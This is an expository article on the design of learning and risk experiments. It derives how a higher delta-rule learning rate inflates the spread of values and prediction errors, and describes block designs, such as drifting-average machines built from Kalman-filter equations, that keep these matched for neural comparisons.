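# Experiments that change a learner's learning rate or risk attitude while values and prediction errors stay matched

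## What does it mean to move a parameter while trial variables stay matched?

A learning rate describes how much a learner revises an expectation after each new outcome. A risk attitude describes how strongly someone prefers or avoids a gamble when the alternative is a sure amount worth the same on average. Psychologists, economists and neuroscientists estimate both from behaviour, and many also want to know which neurons, brain regions or units of an artificial network are more active when learning is fast or when the chooser is more willing to take risks. One way to find out is to change the learning rate or the risk attitude between one run of trials and the next, keep the trials otherwise alike, and compare the activity.

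Most research on the neural basis of learning has tracked quantities that change from trial to trial. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (Jensen, 2023) describes the foundational recordings, in which midbrain dopamine neurons fired according to the difference between the reward an animal received and the reward it expected. *Computational modelling of social cognition and behaviour* (Lockwood and Klein-Flügge, 2020) pooled 93 imaging studies of this difference in people and found the most robust response in the ventral striatum, a region deep in the forebrain. A learning rate can't be tracked this way because it keeps a single value for the whole session.

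### One learner, two blocks

Imagine a player at a slot machine that pays either 100 points or nothing. On each trial she can take whatever the machine pays or a sure 50 points. The screen then shows what the machine paid, whichever option she took. She plays two blocks, each a run of trials under one condition. Before block 1, the experimenter tells her that the machine's odds will stay the same throughout. Before block 2, the experimenter tells her that the odds may change at any moment, but the machine pays out the same sequence in both blocks. Suppose the second instruction makes her learn faster.

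The usual model of her learning is the delta rule:

δ(t) = r(t) − V(t)

V(t+1) = V(t) + αδ(t)

Here V(t), the value, is the reward she expects from the machine on trial t, and r(t) is the reward she receives. The prediction error δ(t) is r(t) − V(t). The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of that error she adds to her expectation. Suppose she starts each block expecting 50 points, and the machine gives her 100, 0 and 100. Her learning rate is 0.2 in block 1 and 0.5 in block 2.

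| Trial | Payout | V in block 1 (α = 0.2) | δ in block 1 | V in block 2 (α = 0.5) | δ in block 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 50 | +50 | 50 | +50 |
| 2 | 0 | 60 | −60 | 75 | −75 |
| 3 | 100 | 48 | +52 | 37.5 | +62.5 |
| 4 | – | 58.4 | – | 68.75 | – |

In block 1, the first payout exceeds her expectation by 50. She adds a fifth of that error and enters trial 2 expecting 60. The machine then pays nothing, so the error is −60 and her expectation falls by 12 to 48. In block 2 she adds half of each error, so her expectation swings further. The learning rate also determines how quickly the influence of past payouts fades. If we expand the update rule, the latest payout has weight α in her expectation, the one before it α(1 − α), the one before that α(1 − α)², and so on. The first three weights are 0.20, 0.16 and 0.13 at α = 0.2, and 0.50, 0.25 and 0.13 at α = 0.5.

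An expectation is not yet a choice. The softmax rule turns one into the other, and for this player it takes the form

P(machine) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(V − 50)))

where 50 is the sure amount and β, the inverse temperature, measures how strictly her choices follow the difference in value. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she takes the better option almost every time. With β = 0.05, the first win leaves her choosing the machine with probability 0.62 in block 1 and 0.78 in block 2. The size of β depends on the units. If the experimenter counted in hundreds of points, the same behaviour would give β = 5.

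So far, the value of a reward has been its number of points. To describe risk attitude, modellers pass each amount x through a utility function, often a power function, u(x) = x^ρ for gains. Suppose the player knows that the machine pays 100 points half the time and nothing otherwise. If ρ = 1, the machine and the sure 50 points are worth the same to her. If ρ = 0.5, the machine's expected utility is ½ × 10 = 5, while the utility of the sure 50 is about 7.1, and she would trade the machine for any sure payment above 25 points. If ρ is above 1, she prefers the machine to the sure 50.

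Losses have their own weight, λ, so that u(x) = −λ|x|^ρ when x is negative. With λ = 2 and ρ = 1, a coin toss for plus or minus 100 has an expected utility of ½ × 100 − ½ × 200 = −50, so a learner refuses it. She would want to win at least twice what she stands to lose. *Validating the PVL-Delta model for the Iowa gambling task* (Steingroever, Wetzels and Wagenmakers, 2013) examines a model that combines these pieces for a card game with wins and occasional large losses. The model converts each outcome into a utility, learns from that utility with the delta rule, and chooses with softmax. In such a model the prediction error is in units of utility, so changing λ changes the error on every losing trial even if the cards are identical.

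### From choices to a fitted parameter

Researchers can't observe α directly, so they estimate it by finding the value that makes the player's actual choices most probable. This value is the fitted parameter. Suppose she chooses the machine on trial 1, the machine again on trial 2 after the win, the sure amount on trial 3 after the zero, and the machine on trial 4. Softmax gives each choice a probability, and the product of these probabilities is the likelihood of the whole sequence. With β at 0.05, the likelihood is 0.10 if α = 0.2 and 0.18 if α = 0.5, so the higher learning rate fits her choices better. In practice a session has hundreds of trials, and the product becomes too small for a computer to handle well, so the fitting program adds up the logarithms of the probabilities instead. It then searches for the best combination of parameters, preferably from several starting points, since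 a search can get stuck on a combination that is only locally best.

The same four choices also show how a change in one parameter can be mistaken for a change in another. If α stays at 0.2 and β rises to 0.125, the likelihood rises to 0.16, nearly as high as the faster learner's. A player who has only become more decisive can therefore look like one who learns faster. Wilson and Collins (2019), in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, recommend checking for this with parameter recovery, which means simulating learners with known parameters, fitting the simulated choices, and comparing the fitted parameters with the true ones. They did this 1,000 times for the delta rule with softmax, with 1,000 trials in each run and two machines that paid 1 with probability 0.2 and 0.8. Agreement was fairly good overall, but the fit recovered β well only between about 1 and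 10, and it recovered α less well when β was outside that range. A thousand trials is also far more than most people will complete in a scanner. Wilson and Collins point out that recovery is a best case, because the simulated learner follows the model and a person probably doesn't.

Once researchers have the parameters, they usually run the model over the session to get a value and a prediction error for each trial. They then regress the brain signal on those two series to find regions whose activity rises and falls with them. *Is Model Fitting Necessary for Model-Based fMRI?* (Wilson and Niv, 2015) describes this standard sequence. The learning rate itself cannot enter such a regression. It is 0.2 on every trial of block 1, so brain activity in that block cannot correlate with it, and the regression already includes a constant for the baseline.

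Trying different learning rates to see which series of values best fits the brain signal looks like a poor approach, because Wilson and Niv found that even gross errors in the learning rate barely changed the neural results, both in theory and in two existing data sets. Another possibility is to compare people who happen to learn at different rates, but they also differ in many other ways. The remaining option is to change the parameter within the same person.

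### What the comparison of blocks has to secure

The conclusion the experimenter wants is that activation differs between the two blocks because the learning rate differs. In the regression, α is now 0.2 throughout one block and 0.5 throughout the other, so it varies at last. Unfortunately anything else that differs between the blocks varies in exactly the same pattern. This is the old subtraction method of brain imaging, which contrasts average activity under two conditions, and which the trial-by-trial approach was supposed to improve on. The inference holds only if four things are true:

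1. The intended parameter moves. The player's learning rate really is higher in block 2.
2. Other parameters do not. Her inverse temperature, risk attitude and loss aversion stay where they were.
3. Trial variables match. Rewards, values and prediction errors are alike in the two blocks.
4. Time, order and cues balance. Neither block always comes later, or always comes with a particular screen or sentence.

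A manipulation may not change the parameter it was designed to change. Steingroever and colleagues tested this by fitting their model to card-game data that Wetzels and colleagues had collected earlier from groups of 16 to 20 people. One group had to memorise five numbers after each choice, which should have made them forget earlier outcomes and so raised their learning rate. The learning rate showed no clear change, but choices became noticeably less consistent. Steingroever and colleagues acknowledge that the memory task may not have worked as intended. If these players had been scanned, a researcher relying on the design would have attributed any difference in activation to learning rate, when the measured change was in something close to β. Holding five numbers in mind presumably also has neural effects of its own. Other manipulations worked better. For example, telling players to attend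 to rewards and make less of losses lowered the fitted loss aversion.

In the same experiment, Wetzels and colleagues told another group that the payoffs might change after every ten trials. Our slot-machine player hears almost the same instruction before block 2, where it is meant to speed up learning. In the card game it was meant to make choices less consistent, and when Steingroever and colleagues fitted their model to the data, the consistency parameter was indeed lower.

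Psychologists say a manipulation has selective influence when it changes one parameter and leaves the rest alone. Strictly selective effects are rare in practice, according to *An illustrative guide to expressing cognitive theories using evidence accumulation modelling*, which covers models of quick decisions in which evidence builds up until it reaches a threshold. In these models, an instruction to hurry is supposed to lower only the threshold. The earlier studies reviewed in *Qualitative speed-accuracy tradeoff effects that cannot be explained by the diffusion model* had mixed results, and several found that hurrying also changed how fast evidence built up and how much time people spent on everything other than deciding. Manipulations of learning rate are probably no more selective. Experimenters should at least let every parameter differ between conditions and examine all of them. *Selective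 alteration of human value decisions with medial frontal tDCS*, a brain-stimulation experiment, did this by fitting both α and β separately for each stimulation condition.

Trial variables matter for two reasons. First, brain regions respond to rewards and prediction errors, so a block with bigger errors will produce different activation regardless of the learning rate. Second, the amounts on offer can change the parameter estimate. Walasek and Stewart (2014), in *How to Make Loss Aversion Disappear and Reverse*, varied the range of gains and losses that people saw while measuring their loss aversion. Across four experiments, they found loss aversion, no loss aversion, and the reverse. A difference in λ, the loss aversion parameter, between two blocks with different stakes may therefore come from the stakes.

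Balance is more routine, but a single pair of blocks can never achieve it. Our player is more practised and more tired in block 2, the scanner's signal has drifted, and she has just read a different sentence. Alternating short blocks deals with much of this, as does reversing the order for half the players. The difference in sentences is harder to balance, but the experimenter can at least replace them with coloured borders and swap the colours between players.

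### Three strengths of matching

"Matched" can mean different things in different designs. The weakest version gives both blocks the same outcome schedule. Our player's machine does this, and the screen shows the payout even when she declines it, so her choices cannot change what she sees. A difference in activation then cannot come from what the machine paid, though the points she collects still depend on her choices. The shared schedule does not equalise what she expects. Over the three worked trials, the size of the prediction error averages 54 points in block 1 and 62.5 in block 2, even though the payouts are identical. This difference is expected because a higher learning rate makes both values and errors more variable, as Katahira and Toyama (2021) illustrate by simulation in *Revisiting the importance of model fitting for model-based fMRI*.

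A stronger design matches the distributions of values and prediction errors across blocks, which removes the objection that one block simply had larger errors. But if the experimenter checks the two distributions separately, the rewards can still differ. For example, a machine with graded payouts might have two trials per block, with values of 40 and 60 and errors of +20 and −20 in both blocks. In one block the low value goes with the positive error, giving payouts of 60 and 40, and in the other it goes with the negative error, giving payouts of 20 and 80. Matching values and errors jointly would also match the rewards, because each reward is the sum of its value and error (r = V + δ). Another weakness is that values and errors, unlike payouts, come from a fitted model, so if the fit is wrong in one block, the match is wrong too.

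The strongest version of matching pairs individual trials, so that each trial in block 1 has a partner in block 2 with the same payout, value and prediction error. Trial 1 in the table is such a pair, with a value of 50 and an error of +50 in both blocks. Trial 2 can't be, because the player left trial 1 expecting 60 in one block and 75 in the other. When the learning rate differs, two consecutive trials can't both match their counterparts in the other block unless the first error is zero. The experimenter has to pick partners from different places in the two blocks, or find some way to reset the expectation. Even then, no design can equalise the amount by which the player revises her expectation, αδ, while δ matches and α differs. On trial 1 that amount is 10 points in block 1 and 25 in block 2. An activation that differs between perfectly paired trials may therefore follow either the learning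 rate or the size of the revision.

Pairing trials is much easier with risk attitude, provided that the player knows the odds and has nothing to learn. The experimenter offers the same gamble against the same sure amount in both blocks, so the trials match in points but not in utility. If ρ falls from 1 to 0.5 between blocks, the gamble goes from being worth as much as the sure 50 points to being worth half as much, and a brain region that tracks subjective value will respond differently to the same offer.

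## Why do values and prediction errors change when only the learning rate changes?

The slot-machine player saw the same three payouts in both blocks, yet her prediction errors were larger in the block where she learned faster. With only three trials per block, that difference could be due to chance. But over a long block, a faster learner's values and prediction errors do vary more, and we can calculate how much more if the learner follows the delta rule.

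Her expectation is a weighted average of past payouts. If she learns slowly, the weight is spread over many payouts and their scatter mostly cancels, but if she learns fast, most of the weight is on the last few, so her expectation varies more. Each prediction error combines the scatter of the new payout with the scatter of the expectation, which depends on the learning rate.

### How widely values and errors spread

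Suppose the payouts in a block are independent of one another, with a fixed mean and variance σ², and the learning rate α stays constant. The delta rule can be rearranged as

V(t+1) = (1 − α)V(t) + αr(t)

V(t) depends only on payouts before trial t, so it is independent of r(t) and the variances of the two terms add:

Var(V(t+1)) = (1 − α)²Var(V(t)) + α²σ²

After enough trials the variance of V stops changing. Writing Var(V) on both sides gives Var(V)[1 − (1 − α)²] = α²σ². The bracket equals α(2 − α), so

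Var(V) = ασ²/(2 − α)

The prediction error is r − V, and r and V are independent, so their variances add as well:

Var(δ) = σ² + Var(V) = 2σ²/(2 − α)

Wilson and Niv derived more general equations, which reduce to these two when rewards are independent. They hold for any fixed reward distribution with finite variance, including a machine that pays all or nothing. Engineers use the same weighted average to monitor factory output, and Montana State University's *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Charts* gives its variance for the early trials too. If the average starts from a fixed value, its variance after n payouts is its final variance times 1 − (1 − α)²ⁿ. Short blocks therefore don't remove the difference between fast and slow learners. After three payouts, the variance has reached 98% of its final value for a learner with α = 0.5 but only 47% for one with α = 0.1, which needs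 about 19 payouts to reach 98%.

Successive errors are also related. As Niv, Duff and Dayan (2005), in *Dopamine, uncertainty and TD learning*, explain, an animal expects more after a reward, so the next reward produces a smaller error. To find the strength of this effect, write the next error as

δ(t+1) = r(t+1) − (1 − α)V(t) − αr(t)

and compare it with the current one, δ(t) = r(t) − V(t). The two share r(t), which contributes −ασ² to their covariance, and V(t), which contributes (1 − α)Var(V). The sum is −ασ²/(2 − α). Dividing by Var(δ) gives a lag-one autocorrelation (the correlation between each error and the next) of −α/2.

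| α | Var(V) | Var(δ) | Lag-one autocorrelation of δ | Mean size of δ, Gaussian payouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.053σ² | 1.05σ² | −0.05 | 0.82σ |
| 0.5 | 0.33σ² | 1.33σ² | −0.25 | 0.92σ |
| 1 | σ² | 2σ² | −0.50 | 1.13σ |

The last row shows a learner who always expects the previous payout again, so her error is the difference between two payouts. When α is close to 0, the expectation hardly moves and the error is just the payout minus a constant. Raising the learning rate can therefore at most double the variance of the errors, but the variance of the values rises more than sixfold between α = 0.1 and α = 0.5.

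### A unit that only seems to follow the learning rate

Suppose the machine now pays amounts that follow a bell curve around 50 points, with a standard deviation of 20. A neuron in the player's brain fires five spikes per second, plus half a spike per second for every point of prediction error, positive or negative. Nothing else affects it. The size of the error averages 16.4 points in a block with α = 0.1 and 18.4 points in a block with α = 0.5, a difference of about 13%. The neuron therefore averages 13.2 spikes per second in the slow block and 14.2 in the fast one, and an experimenter who compared the two would wrongly conclude that it encodes the learning rate.

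The difference in error size is small compared with the variation between trials. Even in a neuron with no other noise, detecting it at the usual threshold of statistical significance would take roughly 300 trials per block. But because the difference is real, collecting more data makes the false result more convincing.

*Feature-specific prediction errors and surprise across macaque fronto-striatal circuits* reports neurons of roughly this kind in the anterior cingulate cortex, the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and two parts of the striatum. Their firing followed the size of prediction errors, regardless of sign. The review *Dopamine, Prediction Error and Beyond* places such signals mainly in the cortex, including the dorsal anterior cingulate, and describes the view that they control how fast an animal learns. If that view is right, large errors raise the learning rate, and by the formula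 above, a high learning rate also produces large errors. Comparing block averages can't separate these two effects.

A neuron that responded in exact proportion to the signed error would not cause this problem, because its responses to positive and negative errors would average to zero in both blocks. But Niv and colleagues note that the firing of dopamine neurons rises by about 270% of baseline for positive errors and falls by only about 55% for negative ones, because their firing rate is already low and cannot go below zero. Their responses therefore don't cancel. If the response is proportional to the size of the error, with a shallower slope for negative errors, the average response is proportional to the mean size of the error, so it would also be about 13% higher in the fast block.

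Researchers may have misinterpreted an effect of this asymmetry before. Fiorillo and colleagues recorded dopamine activity that ramped up before an uncertain reward, and suggested that it represented the uncertainty. Niv and colleagues reproduced the ramp in simulation by averaging asymmetric prediction errors over many trials. The ramp's shape depended on the learning rate, although the simulated neurons represented only prediction errors.

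The all-or-nothing machine from the worked example is an exception, because with even odds the mean size of the error in a long random block doesn't depend on the learning rate. If the player expects 60 points, her error is 40 in size after a win and 60 after a loss. If she expects 75, the sizes are 25 and 75, so the average is 50 either way. (The averages of 54 and 62.5 in the worked example differed because the payouts happened to alternate.) But checking the mean size of the errors is not enough, because their variance differs, and a neuron that responds to squared errors, or only to very large ones, would still be more active in the fast block.

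Values can mislead in the same way, and the effect is bigger. With the graded payouts, the sure 50 points equals the machine's average, so the choice is easier when V is further from 50. This distance averages 3.7 points in the slow block and 9.2 in the fast one. A brain region that is more active during close decisions would therefore be less active in the fast block, and the experimenter might conclude that the region slows learning.

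A brain scanner picks up changes in blood flow that last several seconds, so when trials follow quickly, the signals from neighbouring errors add up. The sum of two successive errors has a variance of 2σ² at any learning rate, because a higher rate makes individual errors larger but also makes successive errors more negatively correlated, and the two effects cancel exactly. Over five trials, the variance of the sum is 4.3σ² at α = 0.1 and 2.6σ² at α = 0.5. A signal that followed signed errors would therefore vary more in the fast block if the experimenter measured each trial separately, but more in the slow block if the measurement added five trials together.

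### Why rescaling the rewards fails

Making the payouts in the fast block less variable can match the variance of either the errors or the values to the slow block, but not both. Reducing the payouts' standard deviation to 89% of its original size matches the variance of the errors, but leaves the variance of the values five times as large as in the slow block. Reducing it to 40% matches the variance of the values, but the variance of the errors is then a fifth of that in the slow block.

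No other scale matches both variances either. Since Var(δ) = σ² + Var(V), two blocks with the same Var(δ) and Var(V) must also have the same σ². For a fixed σ², Var(V) = ασ²/(2 − α) rises with α, so the blocks must also have the same learning rate α.

Dividing one variance by the other gives Var(V)/Var(δ) = α/2, which doesn't depend on σ. The ratio is 0.05 in the slow block and 0.25 in the fast one, which explains the factor of five. Adding a constant to every payout shifts the average value but neither variance. Changing the shape of the payout distribution doesn't help either, because the distribution affects Var(V) and Var(δ) only through its variance.

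### What the experimenter can still change

The proof assumes that payouts are independent, that the comparison includes every trial, and that the player has to learn the values from experience. An experimenter can drop any of these assumptions.

If high payouts tend to follow high payouts, the expectation and the next payout move together, and Var(δ) becomes σ² + Var(V) − 2Cov(r, V). The covariance is larger for the fast learner, whose expectation follows recent payouts more closely. For example, if each payout correlates 0.5 with the one before, 0.25 with the one before that, and so on, the error variance is 0.96σ² at α = 0.1 and 0.89σ² at α = 0.5, so the fast learner now has the smaller errors. Similarly, in Katahira and Toyama's simulations of group comparisons that wrongly assumed a common learning rate, the false difference between groups shrank or even reversed as rewards became more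 autocorrelated. When the correlation between successive payouts is about 0.42, the error variances are equal, but the value variances are still 0.12σ² and 0.51σ². Matching both variances requires a different temporal structure in each block. The two blocks then no longer share a payout sequence, and the change in structure may itself affect how people learn.

Experimenters can compare selected trials instead of designing a special schedule. In *Dopamine transients encode reward prediction errors independent of learning rates*, Mah, Golden and Constantinople (2024) trained rats to start trials for water, with a tone announcing one of five volumes. Some blocks offered only the smaller volumes, some only the larger, and "mixed" blocks offered all five. The 347 rats learned faster in the first ten trials of a mixed block than in the last ten. Mah and colleagues describe the prediction errors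 as comparable in size early and late in the block, because the same volumes were on offer throughout. By the formulas above, that can only be approximately true, and a rat that has just left a block of smaller volumes also starts the mixed block with low expectations.

Mah and colleagues' main test doesn't depend on it, though. In 14 rats, they measured dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens, part of the ventral striatum, and related it to the estimated prediction error separately for early and late trials. If dopamine carried the error multiplied by the learning rate, the slope should have been steeper in early trials, but it wasn't. This is good evidence against a dopamine signal scaled by the learning rate, at least in this region and task. However, the test relies on accurate estimates of the errors, which came from models fitted separately to early and late trials. Selecting trials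 with the same error also can't equalise the errors that preceded them, because the autocorrelation of the errors depends on α.

The last option is to tell the player the value. In each block, the experimenter could add a few trials with a new machine and tell the player on screen that it pays 100 points half the time. If she believes this, she expects 50 points in both blocks, and a win gives a prediction error of +50 in both. Katahira and Toyama similarly suggest that the results of a depression study by Rutledge and colleagues, which showed participants the expected value of each option, may be free of the bias that comes from estimating values with the wrong learning rate. The drawback is that the player has nothing to learn on these trials. A brain region that represents the learning rate only while she is updating an expectation might show no difference between blocks, so a null result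 would be hard to interpret.

### Matched offers and matched subjective values

Risk attitude raises a parallel problem even when there is nothing to learn. Identical offers match in points but not in subjective value. When ρ falls from 1 to 0.5, the earlier even-odds gamble for 100 points or nothing drops from being worth a sure 50 points to being worth a sure 25, while every sure amount is still worth itself. If we instead fix the utility scale so that 0 and 100 points have the same utility in both blocks, the gamble is worth 50 units in each, but the sure 50 points is worth 50 units in one block and 71 in the other. Changing the scale moves the mismatch from the gamble to the sure amount. The experimenter could double the prize in the second block to make the gamble worth a sure 50 points again, but then the offers would differ. She can't keep every offer identical and also match its subjective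 value, because a player who valued every gamble at the same sure amount in both blocks would have the same risk attitude in both.

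## How can blocks be built so that values and prediction errors match?

If payouts are independent of one another, no rescaling can give a fast and a slow learner the same spread of both values and errors. The experimenter can match both spreads by letting the machine's average payout change during the block. How fast the average changes and how widely payouts scatter around it together determine how fast a player ought to learn, and many combinations of the two give the player errors of the same size.

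### A machine whose average drifts

Suppose the machine's true average takes a small random step after every trial, and each payout scatters around the current average. The variance of the steps is the drift variance, ν, which measures volatility. The variance of the scatter is the observation noise, σ². Piray and Daw (2021), in *A model for learning based on the joint estimation of stochasticity*, start from the best possible learner for such a machine when both variances are known, which is called the Kalman filter. It is the delta rule with a learning rate that depends on uncertainty. Before each payout the learner has an expectation V and an uncertainty P, the variance of the gap between V and the true average. Her learning rate is

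α = P/(P + σ²)

so she learns faster when she is unsure of the average, and more slowly when single payouts are unreliable. Each payout shrinks her uncertainty to (1 − α)P, and the next step of the average adds ν to it.

After enough trials the shrinking and the adding cancel. Then P = (1 − α)P + ν, or αP = ν. Her prediction error combines the gap between V and the true average with the scatter of the payout, so its variance, which we can call S, is P + σ². Since α = P/S, we have P = αS, and therefore

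σ² = (1 − α)S and ν = α²S

The experimenter picks one S for both blocks and a learning rate for each, then uses these two equations to calculate the noise and drift. The following pair of blocks is a hypothetical worked example. The last three rows use S = 400, so errors have a standard deviation of 20 points.

| | Slow block | Fast block |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate of the best learner | 0.1 | 0.5 |
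| Observation noise, σ² | 0.9S | 0.5S |
| Drift variance, ν | 0.01S | 0.25S |
| Standard deviation of the scatter | 19.0 points | 14.1 points |
| Standard deviation of one step | 2.0 points | 10.0 points |
| Standard deviation of δ | 20 points | 20 points |

If the steps and the scatter are normally distributed, the errors are too, with the same distribution in both blocks. Successive errors are also uncorrelated in both, because a learner who could predict her next error from the last one could improve her predictions, and the Kalman filter's predictions are already optimal. The neuron from the previous section, which fires half a spike per second for each point of error, would now average 13 spikes per second in each block.

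The player has to work out which kind of block she is in from the order of the payouts, because she can't tell from the size of her errors. Piray and Daw point out that drift and noise both make payouts more variable, but drift makes neighbouring payouts more alike and noise makes them less alike.

### A player who adapts only partly

Real players probably won't reach 0.1 and 0.5 exactly. For a delta-rule learner with any constant α, the gap between the true average and V shrinks by a factor of 1 − α on each trial, while the scatter and the new step add α²σ² + ν to its variance. The gap therefore settles at a variance of (α²σ² + ν)/(α(2 − α)), and adding the scatter of the next payout gives

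Var(δ) = (2ασ² + ν)/(α(2 − α))

The equations that Wilson and Niv derived for drifting rewards reduce to the same formula when the average is free to wander. Suppose the player moves only part of the way, to 0.2 in the slow block and 0.4 in the fast one. Her error variance is then 1.03S and 1.02S, so the match hardly suffers. To see why, we can substitute the recipe into the formula, writing α* for the learning rate that the block was built for:

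Var(δ) = S[1 + (α − α*)²/(α(2 − α))]

The excess error variance depends on the square of the gap between the player's learning rate and the block's target, so small gaps add very little. A player who stays at 0.3 throughout has an error variance of 1.08S in both blocks. The match fails when her learning rate is close to the target in one block and far from it in the other. If she learns at 0.1 throughout, her error variance is S in the slow block and 1.84S in the fast one.

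Partial adaptation disrupts the order of the errors more. With a learning rate of 0.2 in the slow block, she overreacts, and successive errors have a correlation of −0.08. With a rate of 0.4 in the fast block, she underreacts, and the correlation is +0.11. These correlations are small but persist over several trials. If a scanner signal adds up five signed errors, the variance of the sum is 3.9S in the slow block and 6.6S in the fast one, compared with 5S in both for a player who adapted fully. A brain-imaging experiment with closely spaced trials therefore needs a better match than a recording of single neurons, which can separate one trial from the next.

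The misses also differ between people. Fang and Piray (2026), in *Dissociating volatility and stochasticity reveals transdiagnostic computational signatures of psychopathology*, had 2,532 people predict where a hidden bird would drop bags of coins, in four blocks that crossed high and low drift with high and low noise. On average, people learned faster with more drift and more slowly with more noise. But by the study's criteria, 349 people learned faster when the noise increased, and 315 learned more slowly when the drift increased. The experimenter should therefore check the match for each player, because individual mismatches can cancel out in the group average.

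Blocks with similar ranges of payouts can still produce different prediction errors. Pulcu and Browning (2025), in *Humans adapt rationally to approximate estimates of uncertainty*, compared blocks in which the average payout jumped every 9 to 15 trials and payouts scattered little (a standard deviation of 5) with blocks in which the average stayed constant and payouts scattered widely (a standard deviation of 35). They gave the two similar ranges so that players would have to rely on the order of outcomes. This design is sensible for testing whether people can tell noise from change, but unsuitable for comparing activation. In the jumping block, most errors are small and a few are very large. By a rough calculation, a player with a learning rate of 0.5 in that block would have errors with a standard deviation of about 13 points, while a slow learner's errors in the noisy block would have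 a standard deviation at least twice as large.

### Matching the values too

The recipe doesn't control values, and they match badly between blocks. Over 60 trials, the average typically drifts about 15 points from its starting point in the slow block. In the fast block it drifts about 77 points, which would take it off a 0-to-100 scale.

To keep the values in range, the experimenter can pull the average back towards 50 a little on every trial. Wilson and Niv reanalysed data from an experiment of this kind by Daw and colleagues, in which players chose among four options whose averages decayed towards 50 by a factor of 0.9836 per trial. The standard deviation was 2.8 for the steps and 4 for the scatter. By the Kalman equations, the best learning rate for an option the player sees on every trial would be about 0.49, close to that of the fast block here.

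If we measure V as the distance from 50, the best learner's expectation follows

V(t+1) = φV(t) + Kδ(t)

where φ is the fraction of that distance that survives to the next trial, and K is the fraction of the error that enters the next expectation, as α did before. The error is again independent of V and has variance S, so Var(V) = φ²Var(V) + K²S, which gives

Var(V) = K²S/(1 − φ²)

Each block now has two adjustable quantities, K and φ, and a larger K can be paired with a smaller φ to keep Var(V) the same. With K = 0.5 and φ = 0.707, Var(V) is 0.25S/0.5 = 0.5S. With K = 0.1 and φ = 0.990, it is 0.01S/0.02, again 0.5S. Each payout is the sum of V and δ, so its variance is 1.5S in both blocks. To produce these payouts, the machine needs observation noise with variance σ² = (1 − K/φ)S and steps with variance (1 − φ²)(1.5S − σ²). Like the first pair of blocks, this pair has been derived but not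 yet tested in an experiment.

| | Slow block | Fast block |
|---|---|---|
| K | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| φ | 0.990 | 0.707 |
| Observation noise | 0.90S | 0.29S |
| Variance of the steps | 0.012S | 0.60S |
| Var(V) | 0.5S | 0.5S |
| Var(δ) | S | S |
| Variance of payouts | 1.5S | 1.5S |
| Mean size of the update Kδ, for S = 400 | 1.6 points | 8.0 points |
| Correlation of V with V one trial later | 0.99 | 0.71 |
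| Correlation of V with V ten trials later | 0.90 | 0.03 |

The joint distribution of values and errors also matches, because the two are independent in both blocks. The distance between V and the sure 50 points, which made choices easier in the fast block of the previous section, now averages 11.3 points in both blocks. When S = 400, about 4% of payouts would fall outside the range from 0 to 100. Clipping them to this range would disturb the match, so the experimenter should use a longer scale or a smaller S.

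The bottom rows of the table show what still differs. The update is five times as large in the fast block, which no design can avoid if the errors match. Values also change much more slowly in the slow block, so V stays near its starting point over a block of 60 trials. Its standard deviation within a slow block is about 6 points, compared with 13 or 14 in a fast block, although the long-run figure is 14 for both. The values therefore match only over many blocks with different starting points. The experimenter could also generate thousands of sequences and keep pairs whose values have similar spreads, but this would favour unusual slow sequences, which might suggest a faster learning rate to the player.

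The decay φ also differs between the blocks, so a region whose activity reflects how strongly the player expects a return to 50 would look like one that encodes the learning rate. The player may also fail to notice the pull toward 50. If she uses the plain delta rule with α = 0.1 and 0.5, the error variances are 1.00S and 1.12S, but the value variances are 0.60S and 0.94S, and much of the matching is lost. Fitting a model that leaves out the decay may also produce spurious differences in activation. Katahira and Toyama simulated a related mistake with two groups that had the same neural responses to prediction errors but forgot the values of unchosen options at different rates. When the fitted model had no forgetting, the group that forgot faster appeared to respond less to errors, by about one standard deviation.

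Machines whose averages drift can at least be tested over the same period. The experimenter can mix the two kinds of trial in random order, as *Learning environment-specific learning rates* did with two casinos, and let each machine's average change only on its own trials.

### Fixed, yoked and balanced payouts

When an instruction is meant to change the learning rate, the experimenter can use the same payouts in both conditions, as with the slot machine, as long as the player sees every payout. Pulcu and Browning used two shapes whose payouts always added up to £1, so seeing one payout revealed the other.

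Yoking also matches the money that players collect, which otherwise depends on their choices. The experimenter records one player's payouts and gives a partner in the other condition the same payouts in the same order, whatever the partner chooses. The rewards then match exactly, but the partner may notice that her choices don't affect them and stop trying. If she does, her choices are a poor measure of her learning rate, which the experimenter needs to estimate. Her expectations also differ from the first player's, for the same reason that they differ under any shared sequence.

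Asking for predictions instead of choices avoids much of this trouble. In Fang and Piray's task, people moved a bucket to where they expected the next bag to land, and the bucket's position had no effect on the bag. The experimenter can therefore give everyone the same sequence without taking away any control they had. She can also measure the prediction error directly, as the distance between bag and bucket. Fang and Piray estimated each person's learning rate in a block from the slope of bucket movements against these distances, without inferring hidden values from choices.

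If the player states her predictions, the experimenter could also set the prediction errors in advance. The computer would wait for each prediction, add the next error from a prepared list, and pay out the sum. Errors would then match exactly at any learning rate. However, because the payouts would follow her predictions, no learning rate would serve her better than another, and the experimenter would need an instruction or some other means to change it. Values would also vary more when she learned faster.

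When the player already knows the odds, the experimenter can match expected value across cues by making less likely prizes larger. Abler, Herrnberger and colleagues (2009), in *From uncertainty to reward*, scanned 15 men who saw cues for a 25% chance of 120 cents, a 50% chance of 60, a 75% chance of 40, or a certain 30. These four cues differed in uncertainty, but each was worth 30 cents on average. Another four cues offered half the prize at the same odds, so each was worth 15 cents on average.

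The conditions match while the player waits for the outcome, but not once it appears. A win exceeds the expected value by 90 cents at 25% odds but by only 10 cents at 75% odds, while a loss falls short by 30 cents in either case. The average size of the error is 45 cents at 25%, 30 at 50%, 15 at 75% and zero for the certain payment. Abler and colleagues analysed the waiting period separately in one model, which is the right comparison for this design. Their other model fitted a single response to the whole trial, from cue to outcome, and so combined the matched waiting period with the unmatched outcome. Options with equal expected value may also have differed in subjective value, since the men responded faster to the certain payment than to the 50% gamble at both levels of expected value.

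### Choosing trials after the session

If the blocks don't match by design, the experimenter can look for a subset of trials that do. Suppose each block has 100 trials, and she sorts the prediction errors by size into small, medium and large. The slow block has 60, 30 and 10, and the fast block has 40, 35 and 25. She keeps the smaller count in each bin and drops the surplus at random, which leaves each block with 80 trials: 40 small, 30 medium and 10 large errors. Since the result depends on which trials she drops, she should repeat the draw many times and average the results. Errors can still differ within a bin, and narrower bins reduce those differences but lose more trials.

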